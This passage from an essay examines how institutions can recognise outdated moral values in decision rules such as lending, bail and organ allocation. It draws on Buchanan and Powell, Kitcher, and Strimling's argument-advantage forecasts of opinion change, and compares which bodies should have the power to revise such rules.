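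*Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, questions whether better beliefs usually come before better practices. The history of women's suffrage in the United States supports that doubt. Opponents had argued that women were too delicate to vote. Kellogg (2022), reviewing Philip Kitcher's book *Moral Progress*, recounts how women's surge into the workforce near the end of the First World War undercut the claim that they were fragile or mentally unfit. Similarly, a lender that charged everyone the same rate for a year might learn something about fairness that its managers could not have worked out beforehand.

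Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, are warier of defining moral progress. They think it comes in several kinds and that any list of them is provisional, because earlier generations were often wrong about morality and the causes of their errors persist. One kind is "proper de-moralization", in which people rightly stop treating something as wrong. Their example is lending money at interest, a change in moral views that today's lending industry depends on.

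Buchanan and Powell describe conditions that make moral judgments more reliable, rather than a formula. People need good information, including about what happens when everyone follows the norm. They also need to hear from those who disagree, know how norms have changed before, and guard against predictable biases. Buchanan and Powell particularly emphasize inequality as a source of bias. They retell Tocqueville's story of a French aristocrat who wrote to her daughter as a loving grandmother and, in the same letter, approved of torturing a tax protester to death and hanging thirteen others, all of them her neighbors. A committee of senior bankers could be as sincere as she was and as blind about borrowers they never meet.

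These conditions are not neutral. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Fuerstein doubts that a process-based standard can identify progress without privileging liberal values. Fuerstein is criticizing the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, but the objection also applies here. Buchanan and Powell say that they assume a broadly liberal perspective, and someone who gives more weight to religious authority might reject their conditions as well as their examples.

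### Four signs of an outdated value

Institutions still have to choose which rules to reopen, and four signs can help. All of them can mislead.

A value is suspect if it rests on a factual belief that evidence has since refuted, as opposition to women's suffrage did. But a discriminatory rule can keep people from seeing evidence against the belief behind it. Buchanan and Powell point out that where a society bars women from all but basic education, everyday experience will seem to confirm that they are less rational. Similarly, a lender that refuses every divorced applicant never sees any of them repay. This test can also cast doubt on a good value. Suppose a lender stopped pricing loans by sex because its managers believed that men and women repay equally often, and its records later showed a gap of two percentage points. The belief was false, but most people would still object to charging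 one sex more.

A value is also suspect if the people it burdened had no say in forming it. This idea comes from Kitcher, who holds that moral inquiry should begin when accepted morality permits something that people resent and the matter is urgent. The inquiry takes the form of an "ideal conversation", which represents everyone with a stake and considers only proposals consistent with the best available information. A change counts as progress if it would survive an endless series of such conversations. One case that fits, described by Kellogg, is that of Virginia Minor, whom officials in St. Louis refused to register to vote in 1872. She appealed to the Supreme Court, where nine men ruled against her. American women gained a constitutional right to vote only in 1920.

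A rule can protect people who have no say in it, as the rule that stops children from taking out loans does. People can also accept a norm that harms them. Buchanan and Powell describe gay people who have absorbed the belief that homosexuality is sinful and who deny themselves love even when nobody else would punish them. Such people may feel guilt instead of resentment, so a process that waits for complaints will miss them. Kitcher partly allows for this by asking societies to review periodically, even if nobody objects, whether they can justify limiting the kinds of life open to some groups. His argument also supports scheduled reviews of decision rules.

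Past reversals in opinion surveys suggest that a value is transient. Gallup found that 42 percent of Americans favored the death penalty for murder in 1966, 80 percent in 1994 and 53 percent in 2024. A court system that had set its bail thresholds to match public opinion in 1994 would have locked in a peak in punitive opinion. But reversals don't show which position was right. Buchanan and Powell argue that societies become more inclusive mainly in favorable conditions and can lose those gains when conditions turn harsh. If support for a minority's rights collapses in a recession and later recovers, surveys will show two reversals, even though the recession was not a good reason to weaken those rights.

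The remaining sign that a value is outdated is that it loses support when people hear the arguments. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* explains the rapid growth in support for gay rights this way. Supporters of same-sex marriage appeal to fairness, while opponents appeal to authority and purity, and arguments based on authority and purity lose support over time. Opinion on euthanasia has moved more slowly because both sides have strong arguments.

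Surviving debate is not a reliable sign that a firmly held value is sound. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review evidence that the more people see an attitude as a moral matter, the less persuasive arguments change it. A prejudice held as a moral conviction could therefore survive a debate that would change people's minds about a sound but weakly held opinion. The kind of argument also matters. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments about nine moral issues. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* reports that arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative. A value based on loyalty or tradition may therefore lose support whether or not it is outdated.

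### Predicting changes in opinion

Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues have developed a method of forecasting changes in moral opinion, based on the kinds of argument that liberals and conservatives respond to. In their theory, moral liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while moral conservatives respond equally to those and to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. An opinion that is better supported by arguments about harm, fairness and liberty gradually wins over liberals, and conservatives then hear more people defend it.

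In the mathematical version, the share of conservatives who hold the favored opinion grows by d × s × q × (l − c) each period. Here d is the chance that someone hears an argument, s is the chance that it persuades her, q is the liberal share of the population, and l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion. Conservatives therefore move towards the opinion only while a larger share of liberals hold it.

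*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) describes a measure of an opinion's "argument advantage". Participants answer a yes-or-no moral question, then tick which general arguments on a list support their own answer and which their opponents would use. Suppose the question is whether to ban lenders from charging divorced people more. If 70 percent of participants think fairness supports the ban and 20 percent think it supports allowing the higher charge, the difference is 0.50. If the differences for harm, liberty and violence are 0.30, 0.20 and 0, the ban's advantage is the average of the four, 0.25. People on opposite sides of an issue give nearly the same answers about which arguments support each side, which makes the measure more credible.

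The researchers used past surveys to estimate how fast opinion moves for a given advantage. They published forecasts for 102 opinions before the next round of the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, came out. That round, in 2021, covered 60 of them. The table gives the root mean square error, in percentage points, for their method and two simpler ones. It also shows how each would have done at predicting the 2018 survey from 2010.

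| Method | Error, 2018 survey | Error, 2021 survey | Direction right, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 6.7 | 5.7 | Not applicable |
| Continue the past trend | 5.3 | 5.4 | 60% |
| Argument advantage | 4.5 | 5.4 | 68% |

The researchers had set out to beat the assumption that opinions would not change, and in 2021 their method did so, but only slightly. It explained 13 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved. The pandemic had forced the survey online, and its response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent, so some of the apparent change in opinion may not be real.

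The forecasts did especially badly on questions connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. When the researchers excluded 14 such questions, the method got the direction right 76 percent of the time and explained 39 percent of the variation. They had not planned this analysis, and they did not report how well a forecaster would have done by always picking the more liberal answer.

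In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies and had 965 people in the United States and Greece rate the arguments. Divorce fits the theory well. The view that it can be justified has an argument advantage of 0.44, and the odds of holding it rose by about 43 percent per decade, enough to raise support from 40 to 49 percent in ten years. Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and change in opinion was 0.63. On 13 issues, one side had an advantage of at least 0.33, and opinion moved toward that side on 12 of them, though several of these issues overlap.

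The exception was the view that legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. It had an advantage of 0.47, but the odds of supporting it fell by about a fifth per decade. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were reacting to growing migration, which the theory does not account for. Support also fell slightly for a view that matters for bail, that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free, even though it had an advantage of 0.31. Another weakness is that the researchers measured the arguments only recently. People may find the case for accepting divorce easy to see partly because most of those around them already accept it.

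An institution could use this method to decide which rules to review first, even for issues that no old surveys cover. But like ProgressGym's extrapolations, the forecast gives no reason to think the predicted opinion is better than the current one.

### The case for stable rules

Even people who expect values to change have reasons to want rules that rarely change. A couple considering divorce, for example, need to know how it would affect the cost of their mortgage. Suppose four yearly polls find that 51, 49, 52 and 48 percent of people would let lenders take divorce into account. A rule that followed the majority would change three times, even though a poll of 1,000 people can easily be off by three points, so perhaps nobody had changed their mind.

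Frequent revision also treats like cases differently. If a court system relaxes its standard in April, a defendant detained in March can fairly ask why someone in the same position went free in May. OPTN could restore patients' waiting time, but a court cannot restore a month spent in jail. This unfairness is a reason to avoid changes that officials may soon reverse, but it is a poor reason to keep detaining people under a bad rule, which would wrong more people.

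The most serious worry is who will hold the power to revise. A body that can declare a prejudice outdated could use the same power against a right. If decision systems had automatically followed public opinion on immigrants' rights, they would have become less protective of immigrants in many countries. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision recognizing a constitutional right to abortion. Supporters of the right think the court misused its power in 2022, while opponents think it did so in 1973.

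Buchanan and Powell mostly favor small improvements, following the philosopher Gerald Gaus. People know too little about a very different society to be confident it would be better, while an ideal close to the present is likely to share the present's blind spots. They accept that gradual reform may leave the deepest injustices in place. To reduce that risk, they want societies to take disadvantaged people's complaints seriously and to tolerate bold experiments in how to live.

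### Protected principles and revisable applications

A common answer to these worries is to protect a few principles and let institutions revise how they apply them. As van der Weij and colleagues observe, the European Union's ban on battery cages changed what animal welfare required of a henhouse without necessarily making animal welfare more important. Similarly, a lending law could require a two-thirds vote of the legislature to remove the principle of equal treatment, but let a regulator revise every two years the list of facts that lenders may use. Borrowers would know when the list might change, and a hostile regulator could not abolish the principle.

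Even if the principle of equal treatment is protected, the regulator could still redefine it. Andrea Lucas of the EEOC and the defenders of New York City's bias audits disagree about counting people by race, but both can appeal to equal treatment, so protecting the principle does not settle which of them is right.

If Moody-Adams is correct that moral progress comes from a deeper grasp of existing concepts, many of the most important moral changes will look like mere changes in how those concepts are applied. Sally Reed won her case under the Fourteenth Amendment in 1971, although the same wording had not helped Virginia Minor in the 1870s. An easy procedure for revising how concepts are applied would therefore cover changes as large as this one, including backward ones.

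The protected principle can also be wrong. Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. If moral knowledge is as provisional as Buchanan and Powell believe, no principle should be beyond revision.

Lawmakers could make protections easier to add than to remove. That would work for protecting borrowers from the divorce penalty, because lenders could spread the cost over all borrowers. It would work less well when people compete for something scarce, such as donor kidneys. Black patients and other patients could each say that the equation that protects them is the one that lets them start waiting earlier.

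### Who could decide

Five kinds of body could plausibly decide that a value is outdated:

| Body | Mandate | Speed | Knowledge | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strong, because voters can remove its members | Often years | Broad but shallow | Lobbying and elections |
| Regulator | Limited to what a statute allows | Months to years | Good on its own industry | Industry, budgets and new governments |
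| Court | Limited to the law and the case | Years, and only if someone sues | Detailed on the parties, weaker on other people | Low once judges are in office |
| Citizen panel | Weak unless a law gives it power | Weeks to months | Everyday experience, plus what experts explain | Whoever chooses the question and the experts |
| System owner | None from the public | Days to months | Best on the system, poor on people it turns away | Revenue and lawsuits |

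Legislatures have the best claim to settle questions that divide the public, but sustained business lobbying can make them give way. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. Legislators may also neglect groups too small to swing an election, such as recently divorced borrowers.

Regulators vary more in how quickly they act. OPTN banned race-based estimates and ordered corrections to waiting times within about five months, while the mortgage regulator took seven years to let lenders use a newer credit score. A regulator's view can also depend on very few people. At the EEOC, one different vote would have kept the reporting requirement.

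Courts can protect people whom the majority ignores if the judges don't share the majority's blind spot. Women won the vote 48 years after Virginia Minor tried to register, through a constitutional amendment rather than a court ruling.

A citizen panel comes closest to Kitcher's ideal conversation. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* emphasizes that he intends his method for real people. The panel's members would have to argue with one another and not just vote, because averaging existing opinions cannot replace debate, as Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics*.

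Choosing panel members is difficult. A random panel of 12 has a 54 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. With 100 members, the chance is below 1 percent. In *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, Lalumera (2025) asks what role experts should have and sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. For example, a borrower furious about years of surcharges belongs on a panel about divorce, but she may find it hard to listen sympathetically to her lender.

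A panel also discusses only what somebody puts on its agenda. Kellogg quotes a commentator on Kitcher who thinks that much moral progress came from oppressed people seizing power, not from conversation. Nobody invited the suffragists, for example, to discuss whether women should vote. Kellogg himself thinks conflict can change the terms of a debate when talking has failed. He credits the 1999 homicide conviction of Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who helped patients die, with moving the argument over assisted death beyond whether it was suicide or murder. Protests and lawsuits may therefore be necessary even where panels exist.

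System owners know their software best and can change it fastest, but nobody chose them to make moral decisions for the public. Buchanan and Powell reject the idea that an elite should guide humanity toward moral progress, and that objection should also apply to the executives of a bank or an AI company. Owners could still be allowed to remove a penalty immediately but need approval to add one.

A regulator is well placed to order a correction when evidence disproves the belief behind a rule. A legislature could decide disputes about values after hearing from a panel that includes the people affected, and courts could hold everyone to the protected principles. Each step should have a deadline, because the owner's rule stays in force until someone changes it. If legislators debate the divorce penalty for six years, a lender that earns $3 million a year from it will collect another $18 million.
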